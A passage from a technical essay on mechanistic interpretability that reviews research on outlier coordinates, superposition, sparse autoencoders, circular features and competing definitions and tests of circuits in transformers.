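In a larger model with 1.4 billion parameters, both changes together cut kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 for the first token and from 352 to 3.0 for all other tokens.

Adam isn't the only cause of outliers, though. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam and the new softmax but gave each coordinate its own normalization scale again, kurtosis went back up to 381. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, who showed only that outliers appear without LayerNorm's special treatment of the axes. That doesn't rule out normalization as a cause once Adam's effect is removed. Outliers seem to have several causes, and removing one can leave the others in place.

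These results are consistent with the algebra, which describes what transformers can compute and not how training sets their weights. The mistake was to use it to predict what training would produce. That mistake may have been fairly harmless for interpretability. Kaul and colleagues noticed that the same coordinates are large whatever the text, and they suspect that these coordinates are by-products of the optimizer with no meaning of their own. If so, a researcher who ignored individual coordinates and looked for meaningful directions wouldn't have missed much.

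*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) goes further and proposes describing transformers only through quantities that don't depend on the choice of axes. This would remove a real redundancy, but a researcher using only these quantities couldn't write down that one coordinate is 20 times larger than the rest.

### Privileged directions

A stream could have special directions even if it had no special axes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of them in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, the method finds the direction in the stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. It does this by averaging, over a thousand prompts, how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer:

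$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final}}}{\partial x_\ell}\right]$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity. Usually only about 25 of these directions are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the stream.

These directions strongly influence what the model can report. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's vector for each concept into a part built from these directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part for that of a different item put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size. MLP layers also amplified these directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Gurnee and colleagues call the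 set of directions a "workspace", after a theory in neuroscience about how the brain shares information between its parts.

The rotation argument is compatible with all of this. Rotating the model also rotates the special directions, because their special status comes from the weights. So "no privileged basis" is a weaker claim than it sounds, and a reader could easily take it to mean that all directions are alike.

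In a blog post about the paper *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), Guda argues that "privileged" should include structure organized around the token the model is about to predict. Nearly any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular, so it is weak evidence that the predicted token's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation, though Guda finds this striking. A scrambling experiment is more interesting. Guda set aside the predicted token's own direction and scrambled the remaining directions with the most variation, which changed the next token for 64% of prompts. Scrambling random directions took about 23 tokens to have any effect. However, directions with more variation carry more of the vector, so scrambling them is a bigger disturbance, and Guda acknowledges that the random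 comparison isn't entirely clean.

### Features as directions, and superposition

Researchers usually write features into the notation like this:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. The idea that features are directions is older than transformers. In earlier models that gave each word a single vector, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" was roughly the vector for "queen".

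A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more than $d$ features. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent the extra features by using directions that aren't quite perpendicular. For example, a plane can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, then measuring along the other two directions gives −0.5, which a neuron can remove by setting negative values to zero. If the first two are both present with strength 1, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. So the scheme works well as long as few features are present at the same time.

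Superposition is only one possible reading of such directions. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* compares two papers that found that the vectors for apparently independent features aren't perpendicular. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* attributed this to superposition, while the other paper explained it very differently.

Crowding also affects the virtual weights that connect one part of a network to another. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson study a one-layer model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its table of direct links from the current token to the next has about 16.8 million entries. All of these links pass through a stream with only 256 dimensions, so training can't set them independently. Getting the useful entries right forces other entries to take unwanted values. They call the useless and harmful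 entries interference weights.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths outweigh it, and this weight hardly affects the output, but anyone who read the table from the top would conclude that the model had learned something strange about "IN".

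Turner, Wu and Batson therefore ranked the virtual weights by how much each one changes the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats, from roughly 3.3. Ranking the weights by size worked much worse. But nearly half of the weights in a random sample helped the model on average, so even a perfect filter would leave far too many to read. They suspect the problem is how they chose to describe the model, since some descriptions of the same model can need far more weights than others.

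Anthropic researchers tried to reproduce the framework's original skip-trigram tables and reported in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the results depended heavily on small details of training. In their best runs, between 25% and 75% of the entries were interpretable, not counting many that copied a token.

### How sparse autoencoders build in the assumption

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns the formula for features into a tool. It works out a strength $f_i \ge 0$ for each entry in its learned list and rebuilds $x$ from their directions. A common version trains the SAE to minimize

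$$\Big\|x-\sum_i f_i\,d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding $x$, and the second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that keeps most of the strengths at zero. Each entry in the list has exactly one direction, so the SAE represents everything it finds in terms of single directions.

This causes trouble when a feature needs two dimensions. Suppose a model stores the months as twelve evenly spaced points around a circle, with January at 0 degrees and February at 30. Four directions, pointing at January, April, July and October, are enough to rebuild all twelve points exactly. February is then 0.87 of the January direction plus 0.5 of the April direction, so its strengths add up to 1.37. If February had its own direction, the total would be 1. The penalty is therefore lowest when every month has its own direction, and the SAE will tend to learn twelve separate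 features. A researcher scanning the list would find a "February feature" and a "March feature" and might never realize that the model arranges the months in a circle.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that this gets worse for continuous features. If a feature fills $m$ dimensions and the SAE can use at most $k < m$ directions at a time, the number of directions it needs grows at least in proportion to

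$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(m-k)/k}$$

where $t$ is the size of the feature and $\varepsilon$ the error one is willing to accept. For a full circle and one direction at a time, an error of 1% takes about 314 directions, and halving the error doubles the number. They also proved that with the penalty shown above, extra directions improve the SAE's score even when it already has enough to rebuild the feature perfectly. That second result doesn't cover SAEs that use other ways of limiting the number of active features.

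In the language model Mistral 7B, researchers found 77 SAE features that respond to the names of months. The 12 most important for representing the months accounted for only 28% of the group's activity. The researchers' own tool replaces each single direction with a small subspace, so one feature can have several dimensions. One of its features captured the whole ring of months in calendar order, though the tool reconstructs the vectors less accurately overall. Changing the formula changed whether the same network appeared to represent the months with one feature or many.

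### Circles in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi already knew to look for a ring because Engels, Michaud and colleagues had found it two years earlier with ordinary SAEs, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). Engels and colleagues reasoned that if an SAE breaks a circle into pieces, the pieces should point in similar directions. So they grouped SAE features with similar directions, rebuilt the model's vectors from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order.

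They needed a definition to distinguish a real two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features side by side. Their definition excludes a feature if one can rotate it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as different breeds of dog. Real data never fits this definition perfectly, so they scored how closely each group of features met it. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

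A model might not use a circle that appears in a plot of its activations. To check, researchers gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then moved the model's position on the circle from one day to another and replaced everything outside that plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector. The model also placed "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday, which suggests that it treats the circle as continuous. GPT-2 has circles too but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it.

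Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and say they don't know why. Such features may be rare, or the search could have missed many of them, because it relied on SAEs to pick out the pieces and on tests of two dimensions at a time. More recent work has found shapes other than circles. Dalili and Mahdavi report that Mistral 7B represents age along a curve, and that moving the vector along this curve makes the model favour "senior" over "child".

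Chris Olah replied to Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's July 2024 update, conceding that his team's definition of a linear representation had combined two claims. The first was that each feature has a single dimension. The second was that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so that combining two features means adding their vectors and making one stronger means scaling up its vector. Olah considered the second claim much deeper. He argued that most interpretability work can continue with small changes if some features have several dimensions, but that if features don't add and scale, "it's back to the drawing board".

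*What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk published by FAR.AI, finds at least three meanings of the phrase in the literature. The new definition still rules things out, and the circles do seem to satisfy it, though it is fair to worry that it saves the hypothesis by redefining it. Engels and colleagues noticed that the points spread out along a further dimension that tracks intensity, which makes the shape more like a cone, as one would expect if making a feature stronger scales its vector. They also agreed with Olah that their circles are linear in this broader sense, since each one lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of the space.

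### A code that isn't linear

A month after Olah's reply, *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) presented a counterexample to the broader claim. The researchers trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and stores its memory of the text in a single vector. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them back.

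The smallest networks stored each symbol at a different scale, much as a decimal number stores its digits. In 0.731, the scale of the 3 marks it as the second digit. All three digits lie along the same line, so no direction picks out the second one. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation, because one has to peel off the larger layers to reach the smaller ones.

They tested each explanation by using it to edit the network's memory. If the explanation was right, swapping one symbol for another in the vector should make the network repeat the edited sequence. The table shows how often this worked for networks with vectors of different lengths.

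| How the edit assumes symbols are stored | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each position in its own linear subspace | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Each pair of neighbours in its own linear subspace | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| By size ("onion") | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

When their vectors were long enough, the networks did use separate directions, as the usual notation would suggest. The result is still a clear counterexample to what *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) and others call the strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent everything linearly. It is much weaker evidence about large language models, which are transformers, have far longer vectors and do much more than repeat nine symbols. However, superposition is also a theory about models with too few dimensions to give each feature a separate direction,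 so it would be risky to assume that large models never use anything similar.

### Whether the notation hid these failures or exposed them

This history arguably counts in the notation's favour, because vaguer ideas wouldn't have failed so visibly. "No privileged basis" implies a kurtosis of 3, and a formula with one direction per feature implies that a circle will be split into pieces. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah similarly argue that anyone who saw the outliers would ask what they represent, but only someone with a mathematical model of the transformer would wonder why they line up with the coordinates. Dettmers had found the outliers without that model, so the algebra contributed a good question about them and eventually an explanation.

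Researchers also continue to make discoveries with linear methods. Engels and colleagues found their circles with SAEs, and when they reused the SAE's plane and a directly fitted plane two layers earlier, the SAE's plane worked better. The workspace study relies on an averaged linear map. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described SAEs as a valuable tool for studying models. Olah remarked in his 2024 reply that imperfect theories can be productive, and the results since then mostly support him.

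These experiments tested networks and had no comparison group of researchers who had learned a different notation, so they can't show how many people trusted a large virtual weight or stopped looking once they had a list of SAE features. The closest thing to evidence about researchers is the order in which Csordás and colleagues tried their ideas. They started with separate linear subspaces for each position, and they said they did this because of the linear representation hypothesis. When that failed for the smaller networks, they tried linear subspaces for pairs of symbols. They looked inside the smallest networks and came up with the onion representation only after that failed too.

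The researchers kept searching because they knew that a network that repeats 97% of sequences perfectly must be storing the symbols somehow. People studying language models rarely have that guarantee. If they search for a concept along every direction and find nothing, they may conclude that the model doesn't represent the concept, even though it could be storing it in a form the search can't detect.

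## What counts as a circuit under different definitions

Once researchers have decided what a network's parts are, they usually look for circuits, which are groups of parts that work together to produce a particular behaviour. The word has had at least four meanings since 2020, and researchers who use different ones can report different circuits in the same network even if none of them has made a mistake.

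### Four definitions

The oldest meaning comes from a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues. *Zoom In* defines a circuit as a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, plus the weights that connect them in the original network. This definition suits questions about how a network builds one feature from others, such as how a car detector in an image-recognition network might combine wheel and window detectors. Because the definition doesn't include a task or a set of inputs, a researcher can answer such questions largely by reading the weights.

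Researchers who study language models more often mean a subset of attention heads and MLP layers that can produce some behaviour with the rest of the network disabled, or "ablated". The most studied example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. Its task is indirect object identification (IOI): after "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should predict "Mary". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe how Wang and colleagues tested the circuit. They replaced the output of every component outside it with that component's average over similar sentences containing three different names. This removes the information about which name appears twice but keeps whatever the sentences have in common. They then compared the gap between the logits for the right and wrong names:

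$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{gap with only the circuit intact}}{\text{gap in the full model}}\times 100\%$$

The circuit scored 87%. With this definition, researchers can ask which components are enough for a task, but they must first choose which sentences to use and which values replace the missing outputs.

Anthropic's attribution graphs went back to features as the parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a substitute for a model's MLP layers that approximates their outputs using a small number of active features. For one prompt at a time, they draw a graph whose nodes include the active features, the input tokens and the likely outputs. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

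$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight between them. They freeze the attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues did, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying D, A and G. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mostly affects where heads attend, which the frozen patterns hide. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added explanations of the attention patterns.

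An attribution graph shows what contributed to one output on one prompt, but strictly speaking it describes a substitute model, not the original. For a small 18-layer model, the substitute and the original chose the same next token on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. Ameisen and colleagues add error terms to each graph to make the outputs match exactly, but they acknowledge that two models with the same outputs can work differently. When they altered features in the original model as a check, later features generally responded as the graph implied, with some exceptions.

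Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, start with an algorithm rather than with parts of the network, and ask when the algorithm is a faithful simplification of what the network does. Suppose a network adds three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. A researcher thinks that it first computes $S=a+b$ and then $S+c$, and guesses which activations hold $S$. Ordinary outputs can't confirm this, because a network that first computes $T=b+c$ and then $a+T$ gives the same sums. The researcher can instead run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 1), then copy those activations from the second run into the first. If they hold $S$, which is 9 in the second run, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If they hold $T$, which is 6, it should output 1 + 6 = 7.

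Geiger and colleagues call such a swap an interchange intervention, and they measure how well an algorithm fits the model by how often the swaps have the effect it predicts. They also show that their theory can express many other methods, including circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders. But someone has to think of the algorithm before testing it, whereas attribution graphs and ablation can find parts that nobody had thought of.

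### How the choice of test affects the answer

Researchers usually call copying activations from one run into another "activation patching". They can put activations from a corrupted input into a normal run to see what breaks, or put activations from a normal run into a corrupted one to see what restores the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a simple example to show that these two directions can give opposite results. In the example, a network computes $y$ from two parts, $a$ and $b$, which are both on (1) in the normal run and off (0) in the corrupted run.

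| What the researcher does | Output if $y$ = $a$ OR $b$ | Output if $y$ = $a$ AND $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupt only $a$, or only $b$ | 1 (nothing breaks) | 0 (breaks) |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Restore only $a$, or only $b$ | 1 (restored) | 0 (no effect) |

With OR, a researcher who corrupts one part at a time would conclude that neither part matters, while one who restores them one at a time would find both. With AND, the results are reversed. The researchers disagree because the first looked for parts that the behaviour needs and the second for parts that are enough to produce it, not because either made an experimental error. "The circuit" could reasonably mean either set of parts.

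Corrupting $a$ and $b$ together would reveal the OR, but testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and far more larger groups. Real models also contain something like OR gates. When researchers disable an important head in the IOI circuit, backup heads take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling the head would show only about 30% of its importance. They admit that backup behaviour doesn't fit well into the usual attempts to define a circuit.

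Causal abstraction works better for this example. A researcher who proposes "$y$ = $a$ OR $b$" as the algorithm can predict every entry in the OR column, so the two directions of patching no longer seem to conflict. But it is hard to think of OR, especially for someone who has only corrupted parts one at a time and believes that neither matters.

The choice of corrupted input also affects which parts of a model researchers find. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that identify the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts that track the language. Parts with the same activations on both prompts won't show up, even if the model needs them to answer.

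### Removing components or connections

Miller and colleagues compared seven studies and found that no two tested their circuits the same way. The studies differed in the size of the circuit's parts, what they replaced activations with, and whether they distinguished between token positions, among other things. One of these choices comes directly from the notation. In the ordinary layered picture of a transformer, the natural experiment is to remove a head's whole output. Writing the residual stream as a sum also lets a researcher remove only the head's contribution to one later head.

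The two descriptions are equivalent only while the network is left intact. They suggest different ways of intervening on it, so choosing one over the other can change an experimental result. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead of whole components, the IOI circuit's score rose substantially. In the version closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

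But testing connections doesn't always raise the score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for the connections that models use in a copying task. When they kept only those connections, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points lower than when they kept every outgoing connection of the components involved. So no simple correction would make studies that use the two methods comparable.

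A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's gap between the two names is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Averaging the gaps first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging each sentence's percentage instead gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first. The other order gave substantially higher scores for their circuit, partly because a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the corrupted run's gap from both numbers, then uses the second order. It picks the smallest circuit its search finds that scores at least 85%. With a cutoff like this, a change in the arithmetic can change which parts of the model a study reports.

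There isn't always a single correct circuit for these methods to approximate. Miller and colleagues give an example using a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly, because researchers compiled it from a program instead of training it. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection matters only because it carries information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activations with those from another input ("resampling") therefore changes nothing, so under this method the connection isn't part of the circuit. But if the activations are replaced with zeros, the model loses the position information and fails, so the connection counts as part of the circuit.

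The distinction had already caused confusion. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy and colleagues graded three automated search methods against the circuit defined by zero ablation, even though all three methods relied on resampling or an approximation of it. None recovered the circuit completely. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, graded all three against the circuit defined by resampling, and got perfect results. The earlier failures were therefore at least partly due to the mismatch between the two definitions.

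Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method is part of the task description. They recommend zero ablation for finding an IOI circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation for finding only the part that picks the right name.

### Choosing the parts

Before running any of these tests, researchers have to decide whether the parts are layers, heads, neurons or something else. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) traces how this choice has changed. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams could inspect every neuron and weight in a network by hand. That became impossible as networks grew, and in the 2010s many researchers turned to visualizations or to methods that explained a prediction without looking inside the model. Around 2017 they began intervening inside networks again, mostly on neurons and whole layers,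 and later on attention heads and on directions that don't line up with any neuron.

Every choice of unit has drawbacks. There are few enough layers to test them all, but it's hard to say what a whole layer does. Neurons and heads are also easy to list, but their mixed roles make them hard to interpret. Learned directions are easier to interpret, but finding them usually takes a separate tool, such as an SAE, whose results may not be faithful to the original model. This history suggests that the size and design of networks influenced the choice at least as much as notation did, since researchers could only study attention heads once networks had them.

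Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much the choice of model parts affects the results. They looked for circuits in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and IOI. They ran the same search once over attention heads and MLP layers, and once over individual MLP neurons. They counted a part as belonging to a task's circuit if it scored in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

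| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in each model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

A reader would conclude from the left column alone that a model uses the same machinery for nearly every example and task, and from the right column alone that each task has its own machinery, most of which changes from one example to the next. These conclusions are compatible because different tasks can use different neurons in the same MLP layer. The models, tasks and search method were the same in both columns, so the comparison is close to a controlled experiment on how one part of a formalism affects what researchers find. SAE features don't seem to solve the problem either,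 since they behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

Mueller and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether a circuit is selective, meaning that it explains one behaviour and little else, because they expect a small and faithful circuit to be selective automatically. The results in the left column are evidence against this expectation, at least for circuits made of heads and MLP layers.

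The search method made a big difference too. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of parts in both by the number in at least one. When the parts were heads and MLP layers, the circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. The circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 on average.

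### How many circuits fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations of a single behaviour could satisfy the same definition. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as computing "$a$ or $b$, but not both", or computing "$a$ without $b$" and "$b$ without $a$" separately and then combining them.

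The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates to the neurons of each circuit. The reverse approach, used by Geiger and colleagues, starts with a candidate algorithm and tests it with interchange interventions. Two algorithms tested this way both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different places. Some of the 85 circuits may just be others with a harmless connection added, so 85 probably overstates the number of distinct explanations. Still, two different algorithms passed a test meant to tell algorithms apart, and that is hard to dismiss.

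It's less clear whether large models also have many valid circuits. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of neurons per hidden layer from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, and language models perform many tasks. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

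Makou and colleagues provide evidence from five real language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In their task, the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and has to predict "D". They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and ran an automated search three times for each condition, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections that the search found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. The different connections therefore need not mean separate mechanisms. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

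Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and ran the same tests, which this time showed a difference. So the variation among the 75 circuits probably came from the search and not from the models. This problem is milder than the one Méloux and colleagues found, because the 75 circuits differ in their connections but seem to carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select.

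When several circuits pass, the one with the highest faithfulness may not be the one that best reproduces the full model's answers on new prompts. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of same-sized circuits that four automated methods had found for well-known language-model tasks. They based faithfulness on how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They also measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts when activations from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit. The circuit with higher faithfulness did worse on this second measure in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

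In another experiment, they made variants of published circuits by swapping some of the parts. On a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year, the two measures disagreed on 4.4% of pairs when both used activations from other prompts, and on 53.4% when faithfulness used zeros instead.

These figures don't show that selecting circuits by faithfulness gives the wrong mechanism that often. The second measure is also an ablation test, so some of the 53.4% is just disagreement between two ways of ablating. The measures can also disagree when neither circuit is obviously the better account of how the model works. If the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49, a circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has nearly the same probabilities but the wrong answer. A circuit that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has the right answer but very different probabilities.

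Geng and colleagues have stronger evidence from InterpBench, a benchmark of small models with known mechanisms. In one of these models, they compared the known mechanism with altered versions of it. When they measured faithfulness by replacing activations with zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in 72% of comparisons, even though it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Disagreements about borderline answers can't explain a gap that large. When they used activations from other prompts instead of zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in only 1.1% of comparisons, so the result is mainly a reason to distrust replacing activations with zeros.

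### Whether the parts belong to the researcher or the network

These results bear on a dispute about whether researchers discover the parts of a circuit or choose them. The argument for choice is that researchers must define the variables before they can run a causal experiment. For example, a researcher who claims that a head "tracks politeness" must first decide what counts as polite. Causal abstraction also requires a rule for translating activations into the algorithm's variables. If this rule can be arbitrarily complicated, it can compute the answer itself, and then almost any algorithm will seem to fit. Requiring each variable to be a direction or a flat subspace helps prevent this, but it assumes that the network stores variables that way, and the recurrent networks that stored symbols by size show that this assumption can fail.

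Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the opposite view. They think a network that has learned to generalize already contains an explanation of its behaviour, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. On this view, an explanation has to produce the right outputs, and its intermediate steps have to match the network's activations layer by layer. That standard would probably rule out many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted, but researchers would still have to decide which activations correspond to which step.

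Researchers choose the variables, but experiments limit which choices work. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every activation in a network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. In the example with three numbers, the researcher invented both $S$ and $T$, but the network determines whether the output after the swap is 12 or 7, so predictions based on a badly chosen variable will fail.

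This reply seems right, but more than one choice may still pass. Méloux and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of the networks in their experiments had exactly one algorithm and location that passed. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Physicists use both without much trouble. Researchers who only want to predict what a model will do may not need a unique circuit either.

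Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to change the model. If a developer removes a circuit for a dangerous ability but the model has a backup, the ability may survive. If the circuit consists of heads and MLP layers, Li and Subramani's results suggest that removing it could damage unrelated abilities about as much as the dangerous one.

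## Other formalisms and architectures that do not fit the notation

Most of the rival definitions of a circuit assume that the parts of a network pass information through a running sum. Other researchers describe transformers as programs, moving particles, points in a landscape or sums of weight components, and this leads them to ask different questions. Several AI companies have started building models without a plain running sum, so researchers can now check how much of the usual picture depended on it.

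### Transformers as programs

*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language for describing what a transformer can compute. Its two main operations imitate an attention head. "Select" marks which positions each position attends to, and "aggregate" averages values over the marked positions. For example, to find what proportion of the characters so far are "x", a program selects every position up to the current one and averages a list with 1 for each "x" and 0 for every other character. On "xaxx" it returns 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75.

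Path expansion starts from one trained model, whereas someone who thinks in RASP can ask how many layers any transformer would need for a task, such as checking whether brackets balance. The string "())(" has two opening and two closing brackets, but it is unbalanced because its first three characters include more closing brackets than opening ones. A RASP program can count both types of bracket up to each position, mark the positions where the closing brackets are ahead, and count the marks. The second count depends on the first, so the program has a depth of two.

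Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting. They proved that C-RASP programs of a given depth can do exactly what transformers with that many layers can, provided the transformers round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. They also proved that adding layers always makes some new task possible. In their experiments, the theory predicted how many layers a transformer needed to handle inputs longer than those in its training data. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports that C-RASP predicts this much better than the standard classes of theoretical computer science.

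However, a transformer may not have learned a program that it provably could run. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) notes that RASP includes functions that a transformer could represent in theory but that would be hard for it to learn. Interpretability researchers have also used RASP to build test networks, like the compiled one that Miller and colleagues used, with a compiler called Tracr that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

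### Tokens as moving particles

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, treat each token's vector as the position of a particle, and depth as time. If a network has a great many attention layers and each makes only a small change, the usual additive update turns into a differential equation:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}(t)\,V x_j(t)$$

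Here $V$ corresponds to $W_{OV}$, and the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ change as the particles move. The equation describes all the tokens at once, so a natural question is where they end up as the network gets deeper. The residual stream picture contains the same information but encourages people to follow the contributions to one vector at a time.

A simple example shows how tokens tend to merge. Suppose two tokens sit on a line at 1 and 3, each attends equally to both, and $V$ is 1. Each token then moves by the average of the two positions, so they go to 3 and 5, then 7 and 9, then 15 and 17. The gap stays at 2, but it falls from 67% of the larger position to 12%. Rescaling the vectors, as normalization does, makes the tokens merge.

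Geshkovski and colleagues proved that tokens cluster in this way as time goes to infinity, and that the shape of the limit depends on the eigenvalues of $V$. When the vectors have only one dimension, the attention weights settle at 0 or 1, and a few tokens become "leaders". *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) adds estimates of how quickly the clusters form and connects a two-dimensional case to a standard model of how oscillators synchronize.

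Dong and colleagues had found a similar convergence in networks without skip connections, whereas the particle equation includes them. But the 2023 proofs assume that every layer has the same weights, and the equation has no MLP layers. Real models have different weights in each layer and only a few dozen layers, so the theorem is more useful for deciding what to measure in a real model than for predicting its behavior.

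### The landscape around a trained model

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes a model by how its prediction error, or loss, changes when its weights change. If one thinks of every possible setting of the weights as a place on a map and the loss as its height, training moves the model downhill. The theory measures how much room there is near the bottom. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the formula for the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the trained model's:

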